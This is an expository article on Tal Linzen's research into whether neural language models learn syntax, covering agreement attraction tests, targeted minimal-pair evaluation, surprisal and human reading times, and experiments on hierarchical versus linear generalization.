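# Tal Linzen's research on whether neural language models learn syntax

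## The question of sentence structure and the test of verb agreement

In 2016, the linguist Tal Linzen and his collaborators began studying whether neural networks that learn from plain text also learn how sentences are put together. One example sentence from this research is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." Linzen now teaches linguistics and data science at New York University (NYU) and is also a researcher at Google, according to NYU's page *Tal Linzen*.

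The verb in the example is plural because *keys* is plural, even though the noun next to the verb, *cabinet*, is singular. Linguists explain this with hierarchical structure, in which words group into phrases and phrases nest inside larger phrases. *The cabinet* is part of *to the cabinet*, which is part of *the keys to the cabinet*, and that whole phrase is the subject. The verb agrees with the head of the subject, its main noun, regardless of any other nouns in the phrase.

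A learner could often get agreement right without hierarchical structure by using a linear rule, one stated over word order. "Agree with the most recent noun" works for *The keys are on the table* and for most other English sentences, since the subject usually stands right before its verb. The two kinds of rule give different answers when the noun between subject and verb differs from the subject in number. Such a noun is called an attractor because people, too, sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake. After *The keys to the cabinet*, the most-recent-noun rule yields *is* and the hierarchical rule yields *are*, so a network's choice at that point is evidence of what it has learned. The test has a weakness that mattered later, which is that "agree with the first noun" is also a linear rule and also yields *are* here. Distinguishing that rule from the hierarchical one takes a sentence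 like *Near the cabinets the key is rusting*, where the first noun is not the subject.

Most of these networks are language models, which assign probabilities to words in context, and so to whole sentences. In training, the network receives the beginning of a sentence, with no subjects or verbs labeled, and computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the actual next word will get a higher probability in similar contexts.

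Before Transformers, the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent neural network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a memory, a list of numbers that it updates after each word. When it reaches the verb, anything it retains about *keys* must still be in that list. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, instead uses attention to relate the words of a text to one another, so information from an earlier word need not pass through every word in between. Neither design has phrases or subjects built in. Linzen and Baroni (2020) point out in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* that any grammar such a network has must come from the text it is trained on and general features of its design.

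In *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2019), a reply to an article by the linguist Joe Pater, Linzen explained why linguists should test neural language models. Engineers judged a model by the probability it gave to a fresh random sample of text. Most sentences in such a sample are simple, so a model can score well with little syntax, and linguistic theory can identify the rarer sentences that are informative. Experimental psychologists know how to rule out confounds. For example, an early recurrent network preferred *Is the little boy who is crying hurt?* to *Is the little boy who crying is hurt?*, but this need not reflect knowledge of how English forms questions. A model that looks only at the preceding word has the same preference, because *who is* is more common than *who crying*.

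Linzen also thought this research could be useful to linguistics. Linguists have argued that children must be born with certain constraints on grammar because the speech they hear could not teach them those constraints (the argument from the poverty of the stimulus). Researchers can test this argument by checking whether a network built without such a constraint learns it anyway. Networks, including their mistakes, can also help researchers model how people process sentences.

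### The 2016 experiment

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used verb agreement as a large-scale test. They searched English Wikipedia for sentences with a present-tense verb, cut each one off just before the verb, and recorded whether the verb was singular or plural. This gave them about 1.35 million examples. They used 9% for training, 1% for validation and 90% (about 1.21 million) for testing, because they needed enough examples of the less common constructions.

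Their LSTM was small, with 50 units and 50 numbers to represent each word. It had no access to spelling, so it could not use the plural *-s* and had to learn from context which nouns were plural. In the main condition, called number prediction, the researchers trained the network directly to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural. They trained it 20 times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

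The network got 0.83% of the test sentences wrong, but that figure means little without a comparison. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on only the nouns of each sentence, in their original order, without the verbs, prepositions and other words that signal structure. These noun-only baselines got only 4.2% of sentences wrong with common nouns, and 4.5% when pronouns and names were included. The nouns alone were therefore enough to get agreement right in around 95% of the Wikipedia sentences.

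Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues later reused the data in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (2018). They found that 94.7% of the test sentences have no attractor, 4.3% have one, and only 561 have four. A model could therefore score 94.7% while failing on every sentence with an attractor. Failing on every four-attractor sentence would lower a model's score by less than 0.05 percentage points.

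The LSTM and the baselines differed more on the harder sentences. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the LSTM's error rate was 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. The most-recent-noun rule is wrong on all of these sentences, and the noun-only baselines were wrong on 40% to 46% of them. With four attractors between subject and verb, the LSTM's error rate was 17.6%, while the noun-only baselines' error rates rose as high as 84%, much worse than chance. This gap is probably the best evidence in the study that the LSTM had learned something about structure.

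The network relied heavily on small grammatical words. In sentences with exactly one attractor, Linzen and colleagues found an error rate of 3.2% when no relative clause stood between subject and verb. The rate rose to 9.9% when there was a relative clause that opened with a word like *that*, as in *The landmarks that this article lists here are*, and to 25% when the clause lacked such a word. The behavior of one of the network's 50 units fits this pattern. In *the toys of the boy*, it kept track of the number of *toys*. In *the toys that the boy*, it reset at *that* and switched to *boy*, whose verb comes next. In longer sentences, the effect of the reset wore off and the network made errors.

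These results came from a network trained explicitly on verb number. Neither children nor language models learn language that way, so the researchers repeated the experiment with other training objectives, including ordinary next-word prediction.

| Training objective | What the network receives | What it must produce | Errors on all test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The words before the verb | "Singular" or "plural" | 0.83% |
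| Verb inflection | The words before the verb, and which verb it is | The singular or plural form of that verb | 0.8% |
| Grammaticality judgment | A whole sentence; in half of the training sentences the verb has the wrong number | "Grammatical" or "ungrammatical" | 2.5% |
| Language modeling | The words so far | The next word | 6.78% |

The researchers scored the language model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb. In the opening example, it passed if it gave *are* a higher probability than *is* after processing the five words before the verb.

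The language model's 6.78% error rate was higher than that of the noun-only baselines, although those were trained directly on verb number. It was also higher than the 5.3% error rate of a hypothetical model that gets every sentence with an attractor wrong and every other sentence right. On the hardest sentences the language model did worse than chance, which means that attractors biased it toward the wrong answer.

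Linzen and colleagues also tested a much larger language model from Google, since their own 50-unit network had to predict the next word from 10,000 possibilities and might have had little capacity left for agreement. Google's model was an LSTM with two layers of 8,192 units each and 1.04 billion parameters, trained on a billion words of text. They ran it on 500 sentences for each number of attractors. With one attractor, its error rate was 28.5%, compared with 32.6% for their small model on the same sentences. With four attractors, it did worse than always answering "singular".

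They concluded that next-word prediction "is not by itself sufficient for learning structure-sensitive dependencies", and suggested adding explicit grammatical training where such dependencies matter. They also thought the result counted against this kind of network as a model of how children acquire language. The inference was reasonable, since Google's model was among the best in existence, but it lasted only about two years.

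### The 2018 reversal

Linzen co-wrote the paper that contradicted it. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs only to predict the next word, in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, using 90 million words of Wikipedia text for each language. The networks had up to 650 units per layer. The team also tuned the training settings much more carefully, training 68 variants per language and reporting the average of the five that best predicted new text.

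They also fixed a weakness in the 2016 design. In *dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*, a model could choose *bark* without identifying the subject, because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. So the team made nine nonsense versions of every test sentence, in the style of Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". They replaced each content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form, and left words like *the* and *for* in place. *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. Meaning and familiar word combinations are little help in choosing the verb in a sentence like that.

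The sentences came from treebanks, which are collections of grammatically annotated text, and the agreeing words always had at least three other words between them. The pairings included subject and verb, adjective and noun, and two verbs sharing a subject. As a control, the team trained LSTMs that had access only to the last four words before the one to predict. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

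| Language | Constructions / sentences | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, nonsense | Short-window LSTM, ordinary | Short-window LSTM, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 8 / 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| English | 2 / 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 70.2 | 58.2 |
| Hebrew | 18 / 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 90.9 | 77.5 |
| Russian | 21 / 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 91.5 | 85.7 |

Gulordava and colleagues also recruited Italian speakers online to complete the same Italian sentences by choosing between the singular and the plural form. The speakers were right 94.5% of the time on ordinary sentences and 88.4% on nonsense, only two to three points above the LSTM in each case. The drop from ordinary sentences to nonsense was 6.1 points for people and 6.6 for the LSTM. People and the LSTM also tended to struggle with the same sentences. Given an Italian phrase that translates as "orchard of rules truly pedestrian",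 both favored the form of *pedestrian* that agrees with *rules*, although the intended structure linked it to *orchard*. The LSTM was clearly weaker in some constructions. With two verbs joined by a conjunction, for example, it scored 83.3% on ordinary sentences, while people scored 94.0%.

The short-window columns are a reason for some caution about the other high scores. In Russian nonsense sentences, a network limited to the last four words was already right 85.7% of the time, and unlimited context added only about three points. When exactly three words separate the two agreeing words, the first is still inside the window. In Italian, adjectives between them can also repeat the noun's number. A good part of the accuracy outside English may therefore come from fairly local cues. English nonsense sentences gained the most from longer context, nearly 16 points.

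The networks also did worst in English, though the English test had only 41 sentences in two constructions. One of these, subject-verb agreement across an embedded clause, is close to what the 2016 study tested. Accuracy on it fell from 89.6% for ordinary sentences to 68.7% for nonsense sentences, a large enough drop to suggest that meaning or familiar word combinations helped the English network considerably. In the other construction, two joined verbs, accuracy rose from 67.5% on ordinary sentences to 82.5% on nonsense. Gulordava and colleagues attributed the low accuracy on ordinary sentences to ambiguous items such as *if you have any questions or need/needs*, where *needs* could be a noun. Their random word replacements tended to remove such ambiguities. They suspected that English is hard for these networks because it marks number on few words and many of its words can be either noun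 or verb.

The team challenged the earlier conclusion most directly by running their English LSTM on the 2016 test sentences. They sampled from the sentences with up to two attractors, kept all the usable ones with three (1,329) or four (347), and removed any that occurred in their training text. Their language model far outperformed Google's and did nearly as well as the 2016 network trained directly on verb number.

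One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that some kind of training is insufficient, and there were soon two. Kuncoro and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion. Jia (2019) reports in a blog post that their 350-unit LSTM language model had an error rate of 1.3% with no attractor, 3.0% with one and 13.8% with four. The last figure is lower than the 17.6% error rate of the smaller network that Linzen and colleagues had explicitly trained on verb number.

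It is less clear why the 2016 language models did so badly. Size was part of the reason. Kuncoro and colleagues found that going from 50 to 150 units noticeably improved agreement across attractors, while it improved general word prediction by only about 10%. But Google's model was bigger than any of these and also did badly. Kuncoro's team also pointed to the type of text and the training settings. In their tests, a language model trained on the same billion-word collection as Google's, mostly news, made errors in 20% of cases with four attractors, a lower rate than Google's model had with one in 2016. Gulordava's team credited careful tuning and left the details to later work.

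Linzen and Baroni distinguish whether an LSTM can learn agreement at all, even with explicit instruction, from whether raw text contains enough signal for it to learn agreement unaided. The 2016 study found that an LSTM could learn agreement with explicit instruction, and later work has not contradicted this. The reversal affects only the study's conclusion that raw text was not enough. In his 2019 article, Linzen described the 2016 network as relatively small and accepted the better results, but added that even the improved models made errors about ten times as often with four attractors as with none.

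Linzen cites a 2018 comparison in which a Transformer predicted the average word better than a recurrent network but made three times as many agreement errors in sentences with four attractors. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) then tested BERT, an early Transformer. Goldberg, who had worked on the 2016 study, expected BERT to fail. BERT chose the right verb in 96% to 97% of the 2016 sentences, whether they had one attractor or four, and in 80% to 83% of the English nonsense sentences. The comparison with the LSTMs is not fair, because BERT also had access to the words after the verb, had learned from more text, and was tested on a somewhat reduced set of items. Still, an error rate that does not rise with the number of attractors is very hard to reconcile with the most-recent-noun rule.

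The LSTMs could have done well without learning the hierarchical rule. Kuncoro and colleagues noticed that in around 80% of the test sentences with several attractors, the subject is also the first noun, so a model that always makes the verb agree with the first noun would get most of the hardest items right. When they broke this correlation in a control experiment, they found that their LSTM had been relying on the first noun. Sentences from a corpus contain accidental correlations like this one, which is one reason Linzen turned to sentences built from templates.

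*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), by Lakretz and colleagues, suggests that the English network from the 2018 study had learned both structural rules and rules of thumb based on linear distance. The network is an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. As Linzen and Baroni recount, the researchers switched off its units one at a time and measured the damage to agreement. Two units stored singular and plural for long-distance agreement, and worked with a wider circuit that tracks the structure of the sentence. Other units applied the linear rules. The structural mechanism can deal with only one long-distance agreement at a time. In *The kid that the parents of our neighbour like is tall*, the outer subject, *kid*, occupies it, which leaves only the linear units for *like*. The network has more trouble with *like* than with *is* because the noun nearest to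 *like* is the singular *neighbour*.

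## Minimal pairs and the comparison with human readers

Marvin and Linzen (2018) built the test sentences for *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* from templates to avoid the accidental cues in corpus sentences. A simple template consists of *the*, a noun such as *author* or *pilot*, and a verb such as *laughs* or *smiles*. A program filled the templates with every combination of the listed words, which gave about 350,000 minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ as little as possible.

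The pairs cover three phenomena that depend on hierarchical structure: subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns, and negative polarity items. A reflexive pronoun must refer to a noun in its own clause, so *The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself* is grammatical and the version with *themselves* is not. A negative polarity item is a word like *ever* that, roughly speaking, needs a negation in the right structural position. *No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous* is grammatical, but *The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous* is not, because *no* is inside the relative clause.

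A model passes an item if P(grammatical sentence) > P(ungrammatical sentence). The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Take *The author laughs* and *The author laugh*, with invented numbers. Suppose a model gives *the* a probability of 0.06 at the start of a sentence and *author* 0.0005 after *the*. After *the author*, it gives *laughs* 0.0004 and *laugh* 0.0001. Then:

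- P(*The author laughs*) = 0.06 × 0.0005 × 0.0004 = 0.000000012
- P(*The author laugh*) = 0.06 × 0.0005 × 0.0001 = 0.000000003

The model passes because it gives the grammatical sentence four times the probability of the ungrammatical one. Both probabilities are tiny, but the result depends only on which is higher. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

Marvin and Linzen tested an LSTM with the same settings and training text as the English network of the 2018 study. They also trained a second LSTM to predict both the next word and each word's supertag, a grammatical label that carries a lot of information about how the word combines with its neighbors. For comparison, people recruited online read pairs of sentences and chose the more acceptable sentence in each. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of the constructions.

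| Construction | Example | LSTM | LSTM with supertags | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs/laugh | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| Agreement in a complement clause | The bankers knew the officer smiles/smile | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles/smile | 57 | 69 | 85 |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile/smiles | 56 | 74 | 88 |
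| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims/swim | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love/loves swims | 84 | 89 | 78 |
| Inside an object relative clause, no *that* | The farmer the parents love/loves swims | 71 | 81 | 79 |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | The manager that the architects like doubted himself/themselves | 55 | 56 | 87 |
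| Simple negative polarity | No/Most students have ever lived here | 40 | 48 | 98 |

On agreement, the plain LSTM did well when the subject was the nearest noun before the verb, but scored close to chance when another noun came between them. Its 50% accuracy across object relative clauses averages very different cases. It was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular, but only 18% when the subject was plural and the noun inside the clause was singular, so the inner noun usually determined its choice of verb. It also leaned toward singular verbs, and scored 50% when both nouns were plural.

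The LSTM was more accurate than people on verbs inside object relative clauses, by 84% to 78%, but this lead disappeared when the clause omitted *that*. In these clauses, the verb directly follows its subject, and the competing noun is at the start of the sentence. Marvin and Linzen suggest that the LSTM is sensitive to how close a competing noun is, while people confuse the two subjects even when they are far apart. The LSTM's lead is not good evidence that it had learned more syntax, because agreeing with the most recent noun also gives the right answer here.

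Supertags raised accuracy by 18 points across subject relative clauses but by only 7 across object relative clauses. Accuracy stayed at 52% across object relative clauses without *that*.

These results look much worse than the 81% that the 2018 study found for ordinary English sentences. Marvin and Linzen thought their constructions were probably harder than those in the small treebank used for that figure.

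### What else can decide a comparison

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the method. *No students have ever lived here* and *Most students have ever lived here* differ in their first word, and *most students* is presumably a more common phrase than *no students*. Suppose *Most students have* is ten times as probable as *No students have*, and *ever* is five times as probable after the negative opening. If the remaining words are equally probable in both sentences, the ungrammatical sentence is twice as probable as the grammatical one. The model then fails the item even though it correctly gave *ever* a higher probability after the negation.

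Something like this seems to have happened. Marvin and Linzen also tested a model based on counts of short word sequences, and it scored 6%, far worse than guessing. The LSTM's probabilities for *ever* did differ between the two sentences, but not by enough to offset the difference in their opening words. Marvin and Linzen acknowledged that this contrast was less successful than the agreement pairs, where only the form of one verb changes.

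Word frequency matters in the agreement pairs too. On simple agreement, the LSTM was always right with *is* and *are* but right only 60% of the time with *swims*. The LSTM with supertags handled *himself* and *themselves* perfectly in simple sentences but was at chance with the rarer *herself*.

*What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (2025), which Linzen wrote with Tjuatja, Neubig and Hao, adds to the evidence that word frequency and sentence length both affect the probability a model assigns to a sentence. Length matters because each additional word multiplies that probability by a number below one. Most minimal pairs avoid this problem because their two sentences are equally long, but differences in length make raw probabilities a poor measure of acceptability across unrelated sentences.

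The choice of verbs can also inflate scores. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that the templates use only a handful of verbs, while someone who knows the agreement rule can apply it to any verb. They tested GPT-2 XL, a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, first with the usual verbs and then with a list of 1,265. Its score fell from 96% to 76% when a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, and from 99% to 89% when an object relative clause separated them.

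Newman and colleagues also measured what share of the probability GPT-2 XL gave to these verbs went to correctly inflected forms, and found 84% and 95% for the same two constructions. Across the models they tested, agreement was better for verbs to which the model gave a higher probability in the context. A model can therefore write mostly grammatical text without having a rule that works equally well for every verb.

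Even the lower scores are far above those of the 2018 LSTM, although the comparison is loose because Newman and colleagues scored only the verb, not the whole sentence. That difference could matter, since Marvin and Linzen's plots for object relative clauses show that their LSTM typically gave the grammatical verb the higher probability, despite scoring 50% on whole sentences.

The main successor to the 2018 test set is BLiMP, a collection of 67 English sets with 2,000 sentences each. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) ran it on 25 openly available models, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 (released in 2025). All 25 scored above chance, including one with 14 million parameters. Beating chance is a low standard, and GPT-2 XL had already reached 91% on BLiMP's agreement pairs in tests by Newman and colleagues.

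Some commercial models do not give outsiders access to their word probabilities, so researchers have to ask the models whether a sentence is grammatical. Li and Kim cite work arguing that this method underestimates what a model has learned, since judging a sentence explicitly is a separate skill.

### Where the answers come from

A correct choice between *smiles* and *smile* doesn't show how the network made it. Researchers can look for the cause in the network's internal representations, which are long lists of numbers that can be treated as points in a high-dimensional space. If the network encodes grammatical number linearly, singular and plural subjects differ along a particular direction in that space. Moving a singular subject's representation along this direction should then make the rest of the network process the subject as plural.

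*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) showed that altering a model's encoding of subject number changes the verb form it chooses. This is stronger evidence than finding that the information is present, because a network may store information that it never uses. It does not explain how the network finds the subject. *Counterfactual interventions reveal the causal effect of relative clause representations on agreement prediction* (2021), which Linzen co-wrote, comes closer to that question by showing that a model's representation of relative clauses also affects its choice of verb form.

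Li and Kim looked for something more general, a direction in a model's representations that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences of all kinds. Critics of minimal pairs argue that ungrammatical sentences are also unlikely, so a probability test cannot distinguish grammaticality from likelihood. Li and Kim's method was deliberately simple. They averaged the model's representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately and took the difference between the two averages as the direction. They then classified new sentences by where those sentences fell along it.

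They computed the direction from example sentences in the linguistics literature and tested it on BLiMP. They counted a set as a success if accuracy was at least five points above that of a control with shuffled labels and the difference was significant. The smallest model succeeded on 13% of the sets and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 94%.

To separate grammar from likelihood, Li and Kim recomputed the direction from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points. It should have fallen much further if the direction had tracked only probability. Making the test sentences implausible lowered accuracy by about one point on average.

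This is good evidence that the models represent grammaticality separately from probability, but the signal is not very strong. For English, the five best models averaged only about 67% accuracy with this method, where guessing gives 50%. Li and Kim also did not establish how a network places a sentence on one side or the other, or whether doing so depends on a representation of the sentence's structure.

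### Surprisal and reading times

A model can resemble people by choosing the right sentence, and also by having difficulty with the same sentences. To compare models with people, researchers use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

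According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, how hard a word is to read is proportional to its surprisal. Surprisal from language models predicts reading times fairly well on ordinary text. Linzen's group tested the theory on garden-path sentences, which lead readers toward the wrong structure. In *The girl fed the lamb remained calm*, most readers first take *fed* to be the main verb. At *remained*, they have to work out that somebody fed the girl the lamb. Adding *who was* before *fed* removes the ambiguity, so the extra reading time without those words measures how much being misled slows readers down.

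Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) used ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then used this rate to predict how much garden-path sentences slow readers down. The predicted effects were in the right direction but far too small. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 2,000 participants, who pressed a key to reveal each word, and reported the results in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*.

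*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives a simplified version of the calculation. In sentences like the one about the girl, readers took over 300 milliseconds longer on *remained* and the next two words than in the unambiguous version. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was about 4 bits higher. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, this predicts a slowdown of 8 milliseconds, almost 40 times too small. The gap is smaller for some other constructions and ways of measuring it. The study's 2023 preprint, *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, reports that surprisal also failed to predict which constructions, and which sentences within a construction, were hardest.

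Either the models' predictions differ from people's, or something other than prediction slows readers down. One possible reason that ordinary surprisal underestimated reading difficulty was that it mixes expectations about structure with expectations about particular words. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) isolated the structural part in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, but the predicted slowdowns were still smaller than those of human readers.

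Eye tracking helped show that the models mostly underestimate how much ambiguity makes readers look back at earlier text. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading whole sentences and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. When readers moved on from the critical word without looking back, the ambiguity slowed them by 17 milliseconds at that word, and GPT-2 predicted 12. But readers also looked back from that word 92% more often in the ambiguous sentences, and no model predicted an increase of more than 8%. When they did look back, the ambiguity added 313 milliseconds before they moved past the word, while the largest prediction was 29.

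Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal accounts for uninterrupted reading, and that a separate process of repairing the sentence's structure probably accounts for the rest. Even in uninterrupted reading, though, the slowdown on the word after *remained* in sentences like the one about the girl was three times what GPT-2 predicted. But *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, a study of ungrammatical verbs, found a similar split. Predictability accounted for the slowdown when readers reported no error, and greatly underestimated it when they did.

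In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) challenge the argument against surprisal. They trained GPT-2 further so that its surprisal would match human reading times on garden-path sentences. On held-out sentences, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 73% to 83% of the slowdown on the word after the critical one, compared with 7% to 19% before the extra training. Its predictions for ordinary text also improved, and its BLiMP score fell only from 82% to 80%.

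So a language model with suitable surprisal values can exist. Those values may no longer measure prediction, though, because training could have built the difficulty of repairing a misreading into them. Yoshida and colleagues checked for this using a reading difficulty that researchers usually attribute to memory, and the best model captured only 22% of the human effect. They also worry that surprisal theory becomes impossible to refute if researchers can train the model however they like. Their garden-path data came from key presses, with earlier words hidden, so the result does not cover rereading.

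The gap between models and readers has also grown on ordinary text. Until about 2022, models that predicted the next word better also predicted reading times better. With larger Transformers and more training text, the relationship reversed. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) ruled out the possibility that it reversed because the models had already seen the test passages in training.

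Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that language models now predict text too well to model human readers. One reason is long-term memory. A model trained on trillions of words can probably predict that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, which many people do not know. Proper names are in fact much more predictable to large models than to readers. The other reason is short-term memory, since a Transformer has direct access to every earlier word in its context. As a result, attractors now cause agreement errors far less often in Transformers than in people.

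Oh and Linzen propose training models on about as much text as a person encounters, removing facts that most readers do not know, and making distant words harder to retrieve. They also suggest returning to recurrent networks, because their memory has a fixed size. The evidence for limiting memory is mixed. Several studies improved the match with reading times by favoring recent words, but Oh and Linzen also cite one in which human-like forgetting made the match worse.

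They suggested that strong short-term memory might explain the garden-path results too, because a model could track several possible structures at once. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this idea a few months later and found that it failed. They used networks that build explicit sentence structures as they read, and limited them to between one and 1,000 structures at a time. Keeping only a few structures generally made the predicted slowdowns larger, but still far too small. Even when the researchers removed every correct structure, so that *remained* was ungrammatical under all those left, the networks gave the word too little surprisal to match the human delay.

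## Which rule a model infers from ambiguous examples

Ordinary text contains sentences like *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, so a model that chooses the right verb form in them may have learned the agreement rule from direct evidence. Linzen and his collaborators have also studied which rule networks infer without such evidence. They train a network on examples that fit both a hierarchical rule and a linear one, then test it on sentences where the two rules give different answers.

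This design comes from Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which often uses English yes/no questions as its example. To turn *The zebra does chuckle* into *Does the zebra chuckle?*, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb *does* to the front. A child who heard only short questions like this could infer either of two rules:

- MOVE-MAIN (hierarchical): move the main verb's auxiliary to the front.
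- MOVE-FIRST (linear): move the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front.

The rules come apart for *Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle*. The first auxiliary, *don't*, belongs to the relative clause *that don't dance*, which is part of the subject. The main verb is *chuckle*, and its auxiliary is *do*. MOVE-MAIN therefore gives *Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?*, while MOVE-FIRST gives the ungrammatical *Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?*

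Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias toward hierarchical rules, because they all learn MOVE-MAIN yet hardly ever hear questions that reveal it is the right rule. Some linguists reply that children hear enough of these questions to learn from them. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, though their own count was 0.22%. They also cite experiments in which children consistently used the hierarchical rule from about four and a half.

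An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization over another that fits the same data. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, illustrate this with a learner who hears a blue triangle called a "blick". A learner biased toward shape will conclude that *blick* means "triangle", while one biased toward color will conclude that it means "blue object". Every learner needs some inductive bias, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. The controversial part of Chomsky's argument is that the bias must concern hierarchical structure specifically.

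### Networks with and without trees

McCoy and colleagues trained over 3,500 networks to find out which design features lead to the hierarchical rule. Each network had an encoder, which read a sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the output. The sentences came from a small artificial grammar with 75 words, and each ended with a marker indicating whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question.

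In training, the networks formed questions only from sentences whose first auxiliary was also the main one, such as *the newts do see my yak who does fly*. Sentences with a relative clause in the subject appeared in training only as part of the copying task. The generalization set, used only for testing, required the networks to turn these sentences into questions. The researchers scored only the first word of each question because the networks often made unrelated mistakes later on.

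A network might learn MOVE-MAIN for a reason specific to questions, so McCoy and colleagues added a second task, converting past-tense sentences to the present tense. The subject and the most recent noun always had the same number in the training set but differed in the generalization set. For *my zebra by the yaks swam*, the hierarchical rule gives *swims* and the most-recent-noun rule gives *swim*.

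The researchers tested LSTMs, simple recurrent networks (SRNs), and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which closely resemble LSTMs. Some models also had attention, which gave the decoder access to the encoder's memory at every word. Content-based attention selects parts of that memory using their contents, while location-based attention selects them without using that information. The table gives the median share of hierarchical answers over 100 training runs. It omits the SRN without attention, which failed to learn the training tasks.

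| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| SRN, location-based attention | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| SRN, content-based attention | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GRU, no attention | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GRU, location-based attention | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| GRU, content-based attention | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, no attention | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| LSTM, location-based attention | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, content-based attention | 0.01 | 0.00 |
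| GRU, no attention, with brackets around phrases | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Tree-based GRU, correct trees | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Tree-based GRU, wrong trees | 0.05 | 0.07 |

With location-based attention, LSTMs and GRUs behaved very differently on questions, though engineers often treat them as interchangeable. This seems to be partly because a GRU keeps the numbers in its memory between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's can grow without limit. Unlimited numbers make it easier to count words, and so to keep track of which auxiliary came first. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's memory in the same way, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.43. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.54. Chance also affected scores greatly. SRNs with content-based attention scored anywhere from 0.17 to 0.90, although they differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples.

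On the tense task, every network that read the words in sequence made the verb agree with the most recent noun, so those that had learned MOVE-MAIN did not have a general preference for hierarchical rules. Only the tree-based network followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. It combines words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, following a parse tree that the researchers supplied for each sentence. When they replaced the correct trees with ones that always branched to the right, the hierarchical preference disappeared. An ordinary GRU did not acquire the preference even when brackets marked the correct phrases in its input and output.

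The tree-based network's design biased it toward hierarchical rules but did not prevent it from learning linear ones. When the training examples clearly supported MOVE-FIRST, the network applied that rule every time.

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018), McCoy, Frank and Linzen tested 1,200 networks on questions alone. GRUs with attention usually chose the hierarchical rule, so the researchers leaned toward the view that a network can generalize as humans do without built-in syntactic structure. McCoy and colleagues later concluded that it may need such structure.

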